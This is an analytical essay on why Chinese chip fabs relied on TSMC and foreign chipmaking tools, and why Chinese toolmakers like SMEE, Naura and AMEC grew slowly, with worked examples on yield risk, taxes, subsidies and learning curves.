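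The 2019 figures overstate how much work Chinese designers would normally have sent to Taiwan. In May 2019 the US put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Huawei then had reason to stockpile its own chips and use them in place of American ones. Gizchina's *Huawei Contributed $5.1 Billion In Revenue To TSMC In 2019* (2020) reports that Huawei built up more than 100 days of stock, but gives no source.

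The figures for 2017, the last full year before the ZTE ban, are a better guide, and they still show that SMIC lost a lot of business to TSMC. Chinese customers paid TSMC about $3.6 billion that year, more than SMIC's total revenue of $3.1 billion. HiSilicon accounted for 5 per cent of TSMC's sales that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s HiSilicon becomes first mainland Chinese chip company to enter top 10*. That works out at about $1.6 billion, or half of SMIC's revenue.

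### How HiSilicon divided its orders

HiSilicon had TSMC make its leading phone processors and its chips for network equipment, but it also used SMIC. TechInsights reports that SMIC had been making 28-nanometre chips for HiSilicon since 2016. According to VerWey, Huawei also joined SMIC, Qualcomm and the Belgian research institute IMEC in developing SMIC's 14-nanometre process.

Chinese designers also used TSMC for chips that did not need its most advanced processes. One was the Wi-Fi chip that later moved to HLMC. HiSilicon had TSMC make it at 28 nanometres for the Huawei P40 Pro, a high-end 2020 phone, although SMIC had offered a 28-nanometre process for years. The chip may have needed a variant of the process that SMIC lacked, but more probably HiSilicon already had a working design at TSMC and saw no gain in moving it.

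The Kirin 710, a chip for mid-range phones, was the first Huawei phone processor to move from TSMC to SMIC. TSMC made it on a 12-nanometre process, and in 2020 SMIC began making a version called the Kirin 710A at 14 nanometres. Every SMIC employee in Shanghai received a phone containing the chip, according to PhoneArena's *The 14nm Kirin 710A is SMIC's first chip made for Huawei*. That title is probably wrong, given SMIC's earlier 28-nanometre work for Huawei. Huawei accepted a slightly older process in exchange for a supplier in China, a year after the US put it on the Entity List and months before a new US rule ended TSMC's work for it. HiSilicon's next top-range processors were still due to come from TSMC.

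### What SMIC lost without an anchor customer

An anchor customer is a large, demanding buyer whose steady orders let a supplier invest and improve. HiSilicon and Apple were anchor customers for TSMC's newest processes. Together they provided 37 per cent of TSMC's sales in 2019, and the South China Morning Post attributes much of TSMC's growth to their 7-nanometre phone processors. SMIC had no such customer for its newest process. In 2019, about half of its wafer sales came from processes older than 90 nanometres, and only about 4 per cent came from its 28- and 14-nanometre processes combined.

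Low volume made faults harder to find. After each run, engineers test the chips and map the failures. Failures at the same spot on every wafer suggest a fault in the pattern, while failures that form a scratch or a ring may point to a particular machine. A fault that affects one wafer in 1,000 will appear about once every two months at a fab that processes 500 wafers a month, but 20 times a month at one that processes 20,000. Engineers at the busier fab can find the cause, try a remedy and check the result long before those at the other have enough cases to study. A phone processor is also a severe test of a process, because it is fairly large and densely packed with circuits, and its buyer soon complains when chips run hot or fail.

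SMIC also lost income that it could have spent on the next node. In 2019 it spent $687 million on research and development, more than its gross profit of $642 million. It made an operating profit of $49 million that year only because it recognised $293 million of government funding and a gain from selling subsidiaries. If SMIC had won orders worth the $1.6 billion that HiSilicon spent at TSMC in 2017 and earned its usual margin of about 20 per cent, it would have had roughly $330 million more a year, which is more than the government gave it. That margin is a generous assumption, since a foundry often earns little on a process it has just introduced.

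TSMC depended much less on HiSilicon than HiSilicon did on TSMC. When the US moved to cut off Huawei in 2020, TSMC's chairman said other customers could make up for the lost orders, according to Caixin Global.

When the chip industries of Taiwan and Japan were young, their chipmakers had closer links to local customers than China's did. By 1999 Taiwan's foundries were doing 91 per cent of the fabrication work for Taiwan's designers, according to the second part of VerWey's study. Japan's early chipmakers were often divisions of electronics companies, so they could test new chips in their companies' products and quickly find out what was wrong.

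South Korea does not fit this argument easily. VerWey notes that its companies could not rely on demand at home and invested heavily in manufacturing instead, yet they became leaders in memory chips. This may be because a standard memory chip fits many buyers' devices, so Samsung could sell it around the world without any one customer's help, whereas a foundry can't make a processor until a designer prepares one for its process.

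### What Chinese chip design gained

China also gained from having its chips made in Taiwan. HiSilicon became one of the best chip designers in the world partly because it could use TSMC. Some of its phone and network designs were on a par with Qualcomm's before 2020, according to American Affairs, and SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* puts Huawei slightly ahead. HiSilicon's engineers learned to design for each TSMC process while it was still new, and Huawei's phone sales paid for the next design.

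Chinese chip designers as a whole did much better than Chinese chip manufacturers. By 2021 Chinese companies had about 15 per cent of world chip design sales, according to Lee and Kleinhans. SMIC and Hua Hong, the two Chinese foundries that could compete abroad, together had 7 per cent of the foundry market in 2019. This gap does not prove that access to foreign foundries was the cause, because design and manufacturing differ in many other ways, above all in the cost of a fab. But a Chinese designer of phone processors could hardly have matched Qualcomm using a process several generations older than Qualcomm's.

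If the government had forced HiSilicon to use only Chinese fabs from 2014, its processors would have stayed at 28 nanometres or above for five years, while Qualcomm and Apple moved to 16, 10 and 7. Huawei's phones would have fallen behind, and many buyers would have chosen another brand. About 90 per cent of HiSilicon's sales go to Huawei, so HiSilicon would have needed fewer chips too. SMIC would have gained a captive customer, but that customer's orders would have kept shrinking.

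The skills HiSilicon learned at TSMC later helped SMIC too. When SMIC started 14-nanometre production, HiSilicon already had years of experience with the kind of transistor the process used, and a proven phone processor to adapt. When SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei in 2023, its performance was close to that of Qualcomm chips one to two years old, according to SemiAnalysis. Fuller said at the time that nobody had doubted that HiSilicon could design such a chip, and that the main question had been who could make it.

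This is a good argument against the idea that China should have closed its market to foreign foundries, but it is a weaker reason to discount the damage to SMIC. HiSilicon's experience helped SMIC with its most advanced processes only after HiSilicon had reason to fear losing TSMC. As long as Chinese designers could safely rely on Taiwan, their improvement mostly brought more work to TSMC.

### Could SMIC have filled the orders?

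SMIC could not have made HiSilicon's leading processors. HiSilicon had needed 7-nanometre chips since 2018, and SMIC still could not produce them in commercial volumes in early 2020, as the South China Morning Post noted. A promise of orders in 2014 could not have given SMIC a 16-nanometre process at once, either. TSMC said that year that its research on FinFETs went back more than a decade. Orders can pay for such research and help a fab correct its mistakes, but a phone maker would lose its market while it waited for the results.

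SMIC had a more realistic chance of winning orders for older nodes. Diao said in 2015 that HiSilicon used 16 nanometres only for networking and top-range phone processors, and that all its other designs were still on older technologies. SMIC could probably have made some of these, as it did from 2016. The later transfers to HLMC and to SMIC's 14-nanometre line show that HiSilicon could move a design when it wanted to. TSMC does not publish its Chinese sales by node, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this work SMIC might have won. Even a modest part of it would have given SMIC more practice at 28 nanometres, where it had few orders.

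SMIC would also have needed many more fabs. At the end of 2019 it owned $7.8 billion worth of plant and equipment, or about $2.50 for each dollar of annual revenue. At that rate, it would have needed about $12 billion more in plant and equipment to take over all the orders HiSilicon placed with TSMC that year, which were worth $4.9 billion. That is about six times what SMIC invested in 2019, and the actual cost would have been higher because advanced fabs cost more than SMIC's older ones.

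## Why Chinese chip factories bought foreign machines

SMIC would have had to spend most of that $12 billion abroad. Gerald Yin, the head of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, told a conference in 2018 that machines and materials take 70 to 80 per cent of the money invested in a chip production line, according to *IC设备业面对新挑战* (2018), an article in the Chinese electronics newspaper 中国电子报. He complained that this money was leaving the country. The fabs had good reasons to buy foreign machines, including the time it takes to test a new machine and the losses if it fails.

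### Buying a tool, step by step

Fab engineers first write a specification for each step of their process. The specification for an etching step might cover how deep the cuts must be, how much they may vary across a wafer, how many stray particles the tool may leave and how many wafers it must process per hour. A toolmaker then runs sample wafers on a machine in its own laboratory, and the fab's engineers measure the results.

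Good samples show only that the tool works under careful supervision. Yin estimated that building a working prototype is just 10 per cent of the work of developing a tool. The toolmaker must then build machines that run reliably and cheaply for years, using thousands of parts that have to arrive on time and without defects.

If the samples are good, the toolmaker installs a machine in the fab for a trial. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, recommends starting with batches of up to 100 wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Engineers can run some wafers through the new machine and others through their current one, keep every other step the same, and compare the finished chips.

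A small trial of a new machine puts few wafers at risk, but its results can mislead. Suppose yield normally varies from wafer to wafer by about five percentage points. If engineers compare 100 wafers from each machine, a new machine that lowers yield by one point has about an 8 per cent chance of looking no worse than the old one, and an equally good machine has the same chance of looking at least a point worse. With 2,000 wafers from each, both errors become very unlikely, but the fab risks 20 times as many wafers.

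The fab therefore needs a much longer set of trials, called qualification, before it uses the tool in regular production. Engineers run the machine for long periods and check its reliability and speed, the particles it sheds, and any drift (a gradual change in its results). For a new etching or deposition tool on a leading-edge line, qualification usually takes 18 to 24 months from installation, according to Tom's Hardware. Yin says even the largest foreign toolmakers' new systems typically need two to three years of tuning when leading fabs first install them.

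Chinese fabs could avoid much of the work of tuning new tools by buying foreign ones that other fabs had already tuned. SMIC was usually several years behind TSMC, so by the time it needed a tool for a given node, the foreign toolmaker had often spent years fixing the tool's faults in other companies' fabs. A Chinese toolmaker with a new machine needed SMIC's help to find the faults.

Once a tool has qualified, the fab usually orders more of the same model as it expands, because a different model would need its own trials. The toolmaker also supplies parts and repairs for as long as the machine runs. Lee and Kleinhans count these close relationships, some decades old, among the main barriers to new toolmakers. They also note that chipmakers buy tools only when they build or upgrade a fab, so a toolmaker that loses the first order may wait years for another chance with the same customer.

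### Who pays when a tool fails

A toolmaker can make a trial cheaper by lending the fab a machine and taking payment only if the fab accepts it. But contracts usually limit what a toolmaker owes if its machine spoils wafers or delays production, so the fab bears most of that loss. Even without those limits, a small Chinese toolmaker could hardly have afforded to cover the loss.

The loss can also grow before anyone notices it. A wafer spends weeks or months in a fab, and some faults show up only when engineers test the finished chips. By then, the faulty tool may have processed thousands more wafers.

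A fab manager judged mainly on yield and output has little reason to take this risk. If the Chinese tool works, the company saves some money on equipment. If it fails, the manager misses the month's targets and has to explain why the fab didn't buy the machine its competitors use. Even a successful trial mostly helps other companies, because the toolmaker can fix the faults the trial reveals and sell them the improved machine. Each company would therefore prefer that another go first.

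For similar reasons, fabs hesitate to change suppliers of blank silicon wafers. According to Lee and Kleinhans, wafers of the largest size directly affect a fab's yield but make up only about 5 per cent of its operating costs. A new supplier offering a 20 per cent discount would reduce those costs by just 1 per cent.

### A worked example

A small difference in yield can outweigh a large discount, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a production line makes 20,000 wafers a month worth $2,000 each, or $480 million in sales a year. One step needs four tools. Buying Chinese tools instead of foreign ones saves $1.5 million apiece, or $6 million in total, but lowers yield by one percentage point.

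If one point of yield is worth 1 per cent of sales, the Chinese tools cost the fab $4.8 million a year in lost sales, or $24 million over five years. Subtracting the $6 million saving leaves the foreign tools $18 million better. For the fab to break even, the Chinese toolmaker would have to charge $6 million less per tool than its foreign competitor, so if the foreign tool cost $5 million, the Chinese one would be a bad buy even if it were free.

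Now suppose there is a chance *p* that foreign supply will be cut off during those five years and that the line will stop for six months, losing $240 million of sales. Suppose too that the Chinese tools would prevent this. The expected loss from buying foreign tools is then *p* × $240 million, and the Chinese tools are the better choice when

*p* × $240 million > $18 million, or *p* > 7.5 per cent.

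The result depends heavily on the difference in yield:

| Yield lost with Chinese tools | Cost over five years | Advantage of foreign tools after the price saving | Chinese tools are better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | $6 million | none | 0% |
| 0.5 points | $12 million | $6 million | 2.5% |
| 1 point | $24 million | $18 million | 7.5% |
| 2 points | $48 million | $42 million | 17.5% |

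The example leaves out several things. The yield loss would probably shrink as the toolmaker and the fab gained experience, which favours the Chinese tools. The fab would save some materials and other costs while the line was stopped, so it would lose less than $240 million, although it might also lose customers for good. The example also omits interest and the cost of qualification. That cost could be decisive for a new fab, since the whole $6 million saving equals only four and a half days of the line's output.

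The most important simplification in the example is that replacing the tools for one step protects the whole line. In practice, a fab that buys Chinese etching tools still needs foreign lithography, deposition and inspection tools, so the Chinese tools will not keep the line running if a ban covers all foreign tools. If ten steps depended on foreign tools, each with the same costs as in the example, replacing all of the tools would cost $180 million more than buying foreign ones and would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 75 per cent. A fab could therefore expect a serious risk of a cut-off and still see little point in replacing foreign tools one at a time.

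Before 2018, most Chinese fabs had little reason to expect to lose access to the older tools they were buying. According to CSIS, the US had long restricted sales of advanced tools to China while allowing sales of less advanced ones, a policy stated explicitly in a 2002 government review. The 2018 ZTE ban made a broader cut-off easier to imagine. In 2019, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began looking for alternatives to American suppliers, although no significant US controls yet applied to it.

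### Taxes on imported tools

The Chinese government made foreign tools cheaper for chip factories. From 1 January 1998, the State Council (1997) exempted imported equipment from tariffs and value added tax (VAT) if it was for a project the state wanted to encourage. Both foreign and Chinese investors could use the exemption. According to China Economic Review's *New import exemptions* (1998), the government had announced at the end of 1995 that it would phase out similar benefits for foreign companies, but it changed course as new foreign investment declined. It wanted foreign capital and modern machines, and the effect on Chinese toolmakers was a secondary concern.

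The VAT exemption could give a foreign tool a price advantage. A fab could import a $5 million tool without paying the tax, while a Chinese tool with the same pre-tax price cost $5.85 million at the 17 per cent rate, unless another tax rule reduced the bill. To match the foreign tool's price, the Chinese toolmaker would have had to charge less than $4.3 million before tax.

This advantage had mostly gone by the 2010s. The Information Technology Agreement covers chips and most chipmaking tools, so by the mid-2000s China had largely given up tariffs on the tools, even for buyers without the exemption. In 2009, China let companies deduct the VAT they paid on machinery and ended the VAT exemption for most imported equipment. But the customs administration, 海关总署 (2011), confirmed that fabs working below 250 nanometres, or with investment above 8 billion yuan, could still claim tax breaks on imported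 materials, cleanroom systems and spare parts for their tools.

Chinese toolmakers also needed imported parts, but could get them tax-free only under narrower conditions. 财政部's *关于调整重大技术装备进口税收政策有关目录的通知* (2017), a finance ministry notice on major industrial equipment, exempted a Chinese manufacturer's imported parts from tariffs and VAT only if the ministry's lists included both the parts and the machine it was making. Yin named unequal taxes among the disadvantages Chinese toolmakers faced in 2018, but the newspaper gives no figures for those taxes.

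The government could withdraw tax breaks from imports that competed with Chinese machines. Under the *重大技术装备进口税收政策管理办法* (rules on import taxes for major technical equipment), officials list equipment that China can already make, and buyers of the foreign versions pay the normal import taxes. But the normal tariff on most chipmaking tools was already zero. In 2021, the finance ministry and two other agencies again waived duties on equipment that qualifying fabs imported for their own use, except for items on such lists (Ministry of Finance, 2021). Materials and spare parts qualified only if Chinese suppliers could not make them or could not make them well enough.

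Higher tariffs would probably not have changed many decisions. If the foreign tools in the worked example cost $5 million each, a 10 per cent tariff would add $2 million to the cost of four, far less than their $18 million advantage. The tariff would have to reach 90 per cent to cancel that advantage.

### Subsidies without conditions

The state spent heavily on the chip industry, but little of the money went directly to toolmakers. Yin thought a healthy division would be 20 per cent for chip design, 60 per cent for manufacturing and 20 per cent for equipment and materials. He said in 2018 that production lines were getting 90 per cent and suppliers of equipment and materials less than 5 per cent. By his figures, of every 100 yuan invested in the industry, 63 to 72 yuan went on equipment and materials for production lines, more than twelve times the amount invested in Chinese suppliers. Yin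 ran one of those suppliers, so he stood to gain if they received a larger share.

The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* supports his general point. It estimates that toolmakers received only 2.7 per cent of the money from the Big Fund. The article puts the total at about $150 billion, but the Big Fund itself had secured $21 billion by 2017, and 2.7 per cent of that is less than $600 million.

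Money for fabs could still have helped Chinese toolmakers if the fabs had spent it on Chinese tools, but the main chip subsidies before 2018 generally let the fabs choose, and most bought the foreign tools they would have wanted anyway. Subsidies could even make a Chinese toolmaker's discount less attractive. If a local government pays a third of the equipment bill in the worked example, the fab saves only $4 million by buying Chinese tools but still loses $24 million from the lower yield. This raises the foreign tools' advantage from $18 million to $20 million, and the fab should switch only if *p* exceeds 8.3 per cent.

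### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Foreign chipmakers bought most of the tools sold in China in 2018. They were mostly bringing existing processes there, and a company can save time by installing the same machines it already uses elsewhere. Intel calls its version of this method "Copy Exactly". If a company had used a different etching tool only in China, it would have had to qualify that tool separately and stock another set of spare parts, and its engineers would have found it harder to compare results between plants.

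Foreign-owned fabs make China look like a much larger market for Chinese toolmakers than it was. Managers at headquarters in South Korea, Taiwan or the United States generally chose the tools, and subsidies for the Chinese plants gave them little reason to change. All of the world's ten largest chip companies had some operations in China in 2018, according to VerWey, although some had only research centres or packaging plants.

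A foreign chipmaker could also be a valuable customer for a Chinese toolmaker that met its standards. Lee and Kleinhans cite a 2017 Chinese progress report as stating that TSMC had approved one Chinese tool for its 7-nanometre process. No Chinese-owned fab was close to using such a process, so the toolmaker had to look abroad for the most demanding customer.

### Training and help with the process

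According to CSIS, foreign toolmakers also trained Chinese fabs' staff to use their machines, and could help plan the building, install and repair the tools, and solve problems during production. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers also did paid research on advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese customers or with them.

This help was very valuable to a new fab. An etching machine needs the right mixture of gases, pressure, temperature and electrical power for each material it cuts, and a change that improves one result can make another worse. Foreign toolmakers' engineers had seen similar problems in many fabs and often had a good idea of what to try first. Many of the engineers SMIC had recruited abroad would also have worked with the leading foreign tools.

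A Chinese toolmaker could station engineers near the fab, and it had good reason to give an important first customer more attention than Applied Materials would. But its engineers had worked with fewer machines in fewer fabs, so they knew fewer solutions, and prompt service could only partly make up for their narrower experience.

### Testimony about fabs' reluctance

A former employee of the Chinese toolmaker Naura said that fabs such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and would not seriously consider Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The former employee said the fabs changed their behaviour only after US export restrictions in 2023 left them no choice.

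In May 2026, Chang and Yin appeared together on *Dialogue*, a programme of the state broadcaster CCTV, and urged Chinese fabs to give Chinese tools more time on working production lines. Chang argued that the tools could not improve without such trials. Yin said that Chinese customers still chose foreign tools out of habit.

Chang and Yin were asking fabs to do more than try Chinese tools for the first time. By 2025, Chinese tools made up about 35 per cent of the machines installed in Chinese fabs, according to Sherri Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, and about 23 per cent by purchase value, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean newspaper article. Officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. If fabs still needed persuading in these conditions,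 they had probably been at least as reluctant before 2018, when foreign tools were easier to get and Chinese ones were worse.

All three witnesses had reasons to blame the fabs. Yin sells tools, the former Naura employee used to work for a toolmaker, and Chang, who left SMIC in 2009, is no longer responsible for its yield. Tom's Hardware describes the broadcast as a state-sanctioned appeal, so Chang and Yin were also promoting government policy. They may still be right, but what Yin calls habit may often have been a sensible judgement about risk. Yin himself says that even a leading foreign toolmaker's new system can need years of tuning.

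Fabs also seem to have bought Chinese tools when the tools were good enough. According to TrendForce's *China's AMEC Reportedly Produces Some of the Most Advanced Etching Tools* (2026), Chang said on the programme that SMIC had bought at least 800 machines from AMEC. That is a large number for one customer, though he did not say how many SMIC had bought before 2018. AMEC's etching tools were unusually competitive, so its sales may reveal little about how fabs treated weaker Chinese toolmakers.

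### The fabs' case for foreign tools

SMIC could hardly have started with Chinese machines. According to The China Project, China's industry for making chipmaking machines emerged only in the 2000s, while the leading foreign manufacturers have been in business for 40 to 50 years. Foreign machines let SMIC begin volume production within two years of its founding.

Even when Chinese tools became available, SMIC could hardly afford lower yields. If each percentage point of yield was worth 1 per cent of revenue, a two-point drop across the company in 2019 would have cost it about $62 million, enough to turn that year's small operating profit into a loss. SMIC also had to win over customers who could take their designs to Taiwan instead.

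Lee and Kleinhans similarly judged in 2021 that Chinese tools were still so inferior that a Chinese fab relying on them would have lower yields and use less of its capacity, so it could not compete internationally even on older nodes. If a rule before 2018 had forced fabs to use Chinese tools, Chinese toolmakers would have received more orders at first. But the fabs would have sold fewer chips and had less money to expand, so those orders might soon have fallen.

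The fabs' growth eventually benefited Chinese toolmakers too. By buying foreign machines, SMIC gained thousands of trained employees and a large production business. It could later offer Chinese toolmakers far better trials than a struggling fab could have, and compare their tools with reliable foreign ones.

SMIC's managers could measure the yield and output they got from foreign tools every month, but the drawback of depending on those tools appeared only when supply became uncertain. By 2026, SMIC reportedly had foreign machines standing idle because it could no longer get spare parts and service on normal terms.

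## Why Chinese toolmakers stayed small

When a Chinese fab bought a foreign machine, the Chinese toolmaker that wanted the order lost the income from the sale and several years of information about how its own machine would have performed on a working production line. Toolmakers need that information to find faults and the income to pay the engineers who fix them.

### Few orders, few improvements

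Toolmakers need years of testing with buyers to refine a machine until it meets a fab's demands for yield and speed, according to CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Chinese toolmakers struggled to find buyers willing to do this testing. The leading foreign toolmakers sold to the world's best fabs and could learn from all of them.

A toolmaker can't learn the same things in its own laboratory. Suppose a seal in an etching machine wears out after 30,000 wafers. A laboratory that tests 50 wafers a day would take 600 days to discover this, while a fab that runs 1,000 a day through the machine would take a month. A toolmaker with 100 machines in fabs would also soon know whether all its seals wear out this early or only those from one bad batch.

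The China Project calls the result a "vicious cycle" that also involves parts makers. ASML's most advanced lithography machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss, lasers from Trumpf and vacuum systems from Edwards. China had no comparable group of parts makers, and such companies have little reason to develop a part for a toolmaker that sells a few machines a year. The lack of domestic parts makers probably mattered less for simpler tools before the sanctions, because Chinese toolmakers could buy parts abroad. According to CSIS, American companies could generally sell them critical parts and expert advice until October 2022.

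State research grants helped toolmakers build prototypes. Under the science and technology plan that began in 2006, each grant covered a separate part of the manufacturing process, and together the recipients worked on most kinds of fab tool, The China Project reports. But the toolmakers sold most of their equipment to packaging plants and to factories making solar panels and flat screens, according to Lee and Kleinhans. These sales brought in money and some useful practice, though they could not reveal all the faults a fab would find, since a solar panel still works with flaws that would ruin a chip.

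### A simple learning curve

Economists often describe learning by doing with a curve on which costs or faults fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative use doubles. Suppose a tool's fault rate falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. If *F*(100) is the fault rate after 100 machine-years (one machine-year is one machine running for a year), the rate after *N* machine-years is

*F*(*N*) = *F*(100) × (*N*/100)^−0.32

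The exponent is −0.32 because 2^−0.32 is about 0.8, so doubling *N* leaves 80 per cent of the faults.

Suppose a Chinese and a foreign toolmaker have equally good machines. Each company has 100 machine-years of experience, and its machines average 10 faults per 10,000 wafers. Fabs then buy 10 of the Chinese machines and 200 of the foreign ones, and run them all for ten years.

| Years later | Chinese machine-years | Chinese fault rate | Foreign machine-years | Foreign fault rate |
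|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 110 | 9.7 | 300 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 150 | 8.8 | 1,100 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 8.0 | 2,100 | 3.8 |

The Chinese machine improves every year, but after ten years it still has more than twice as many faults as the foreign one. A fab manager choosing at that point would have good reason to buy the foreign machine, even if the first fabs had chosen it only out of habit. Real Chinese toolmakers were in a worse position because their foreign competitors had started several decades earlier.

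The same arithmetic makes early orders very valuable to a newcomer. If fabs had run 100 of the Chinese machines in the first year, the fault rate would have fallen to 8.0 in one year instead of ten. The foreign toolmaker would need another 2,100 machine-years to cut its own rate by the same percentage. On this curve, the Chinese company begins to close the relative gap once its share of new use exceeds its share of all past use.

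The curve oversimplifies by giving every machine-year equal weight. A year at TSMC may teach a toolmaker more than ten years at a fab that makes simple chips. Toolmakers also redesign their machines for new process nodes, which makes some of their experience obsolete. Engineers who change employers take experience with them.

### The gap in size

Applied Materials spent more on research in 2021 than the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers earned in revenue, according to The China Project. The gap was probably wider before 2018, because the Chinese companies had grown quickly since then.

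Lee and Kleinhans report that every Chinese toolmaker except Naura and AMEC had revenue below $150 million in 2020, while Applied Materials had $17.2 billion. Toolmakers typically spend 11 to 16 per cent of revenue on research. Even if one of the smaller Chinese companies spent 16 per cent and Applied Materials only 11, Applied Materials would still spend almost 80 times as much, $1.9 billion against at most $24 million.

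Applied Materials makes many kinds of tools, so it doesn't spend all of that money competing with one Chinese product. But a small toolmaker, like a small chip designer, spreads its development costs over few sales. If a new etching machine costs $100 million to develop and the company sells 20, it must recover $5 million on each, which may be the machine's full price.

### How the Big Fund divided its money

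The Big Fund could have paid for research that toolmakers' sales were too small to support, but it spent most of its money on fabs. In December 2016, TrendForce calculated that about 60 per cent of the nearly 70 billion yuan the fund had committed was for building fabs. By the end of the first phase, in 2018, equipment and materials together had received 6 per cent of the fund's money, compared with 67 per cent for manufacturing, 17 per cent for chip design, and 10 per cent for packaging and testing, according to *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* (Ebrahimi).

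The China Project's estimate that toolmakers received 2.7 per cent most likely also covers this first phase, though the article does not say so. The article puts total funding at $150 billion, and Bruegel's *Lessons for Europe from China's quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (2022) gives the same figure as the most that the national and local funds together might have provided from 2014 to 2020. The 2.7 per cent also fits within the 6 per cent for equipment and materials, which would leave 3.3 per cent for materials.

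The fund's rules for choosing investments also worked against small toolmakers. Tianfeng Securities (2019), a Chinese broker, writes in *复盘国家大基金投资路线*, a review of the first phase, that the fund made no venture investments and put 70 per cent of its money into the top three companies in each part of the industry. This protected the fund from some losses, but it meant avoiding risky investments such as toolmakers with promising machines and few sales. Tianfeng lists the toolmakers AMEC, Naura, Changchuan and Piotech among the fund's main equipment investments.

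A larger share might not have helped much. CSET judged that the state money available to Chinese toolmakers probably exceeded what such a young industry could use efficiently. Money can pay for engineers and prototypes, but a toolmaker also needs a fab to run its machines. The Big Fund's second phase, which began in 2019, had put 10 per cent of its announced investments into equipment and materials by March 2022, according to Ebrahimi. Equipment became a main focus only in the third phase, launched in 2024 (TrendForce, *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot*, 2026).

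### SMEE and Naura

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which dates from about 2002, is China's best-known maker of lithography machines. The most advanced machine it has offered for use in fabs is for 90 nanometres. Lee and Kleinhans credit it with "mass production" at that node, but The China Project says nobody has verified that any fab uses the machine for mass production. Both could be right if SMEE builds the machines regularly but fabs use them only for trials or research.

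SMEE planned to release a 28-nanometre machine as early as the end of 2021. TechNode's *Semicon China 2025* (2025) reported no sign of it at a Shanghai trade fair that year, only a mention of 90-nanometre equipment in a dark corner at the back of the company's stand.

Fabs could already buy better lithography machines from ASML, Nikon and Canon, so they had little reason to risk a trial of SMEE's 90-nanometre machine. SMEE did sell machines for chip packaging, which Chinese lithography companies still concentrated on in 2025, according to Yole Group. Ebrahimi cites a report that SMEE made an operating profit of 1.2 billion yuan in 2022. Even if that report is accurate, selling packaging machines did not give SMEE years of practice at printing the finest layers of a chip.

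Naura did better by selling many kinds of tools, mostly for less difficult steps. The Big Fund invested in one Beijing toolmaker, NMC, and encouraged it to merge with another, Sevenstar Electronics, to form Naura. By 2019 Naura was the largest Chinese toolmaker, according to Tianfeng. SMIC was using Naura's cleaning tools on a 28-nanometre line in Beijing. The memory maker YMTC had installed Naura's furnaces, which heat wafers to grow oxide layers or spread other elements into the silicon. SMIC and Shanghai Huali had bought the furnaces in batches.

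These orders show that Chinese fabs would buy Chinese tools for some steps even before they lost access to foreign tools. Naura also makes equipment for solar cells and lithium batteries, and industry sources told CSIS that this equipment brought in about 18 per cent of its revenue. This income helped it survive while it waited for fabs to test its chipmaking tools.

### AMEC and the US decision of 2015

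Gerald Yin founded AMEC in Shanghai in 2004, at age 60, with 15 engineers from Silicon Valley. He had worked there for two decades at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). AMEC set out to compete with Lam and Applied Materials, two of the largest makers of etching tools.

Ten years later, SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, told the US government that China could make etching tools comparable to some that American companies needed a licence to sell there. The rules covered tools for making features of 65 nanometres or less. US officials consulted other agencies, asked exporters for information, and visited a Chinese toolmaker and a foundry that was using a Chinese etching tool. In February 2015, they announced in the Federal Register (2015) that China could make enough of these tools, at comparable quality, that the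 controls no longer served their purpose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rules that May in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). The tools stayed on the control list, but American companies could now sell them to civilian customers in China under a licence exception instead of applying for a licence for each sale. The US also proposed that the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, take these tools off their shared list.

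SEMI's American members stood to gain from the change, but the officials had checked SEMI's claim in China themselves. Their finding is good evidence that, three years before the ZTE ban, at least one Chinese toolmaker had a usable etching machine and a foundry had been willing to run it. The notice does not name the toolmaker, but AMEC is the obvious candidate.

In this finding, "comparable" meant only that the Chinese machines were good enough to make the American controls pointless. A machine could meet the 65-nanometre threshold and still be well behind Lam's best. A fab also needs many kinds of etching tools, because different materials and shapes need different treatment. Even years later, Chinese etching machines often could not replace foreign ones, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*.

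The decision also shows how a Chinese toolmaker could lose some of its protection by succeeding. Export controls had made deliveries of American etching tools slower and less certain. Once a Chinese company could make a similar tool, the US made it easier for that company's largest competitors to sell to its customers.

### Why AMEC broke the loop

AMEC's founders brought much of the experience that other Chinese toolmakers had to gain slowly. They already knew how etching machines fail in fabs and what customers complain about. Few Chinese companies could recruit such a team. CSET estimates that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China and that few of them returned, though those who did often got top jobs.

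AMEC also gave fabs a reason to try its machine. Its main etching tool processed two wafers side by side in each chamber, which can raise a fab's output without taking up much more floor space. In AMEC's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Prevails for the Fourth Time*, a press release about a patent case, Yin said customers particularly valued this design. He had an interest in saying so, but a cost advantage like this would help explain why a fab might test a newcomer's tool when it could buy a familiar one.

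Foreign fabs then gave AMEC feedback and credibility that Chinese fabs could not. By 2019, TSMC was using an AMEC etching tool on its 7-nanometre line, according to Tianfeng. TSMC's engineers could find faults that would not have appeared at 28 nanometres, and AMEC could tell cautious managers at Chinese fabs that TSMC had accepted the tool.

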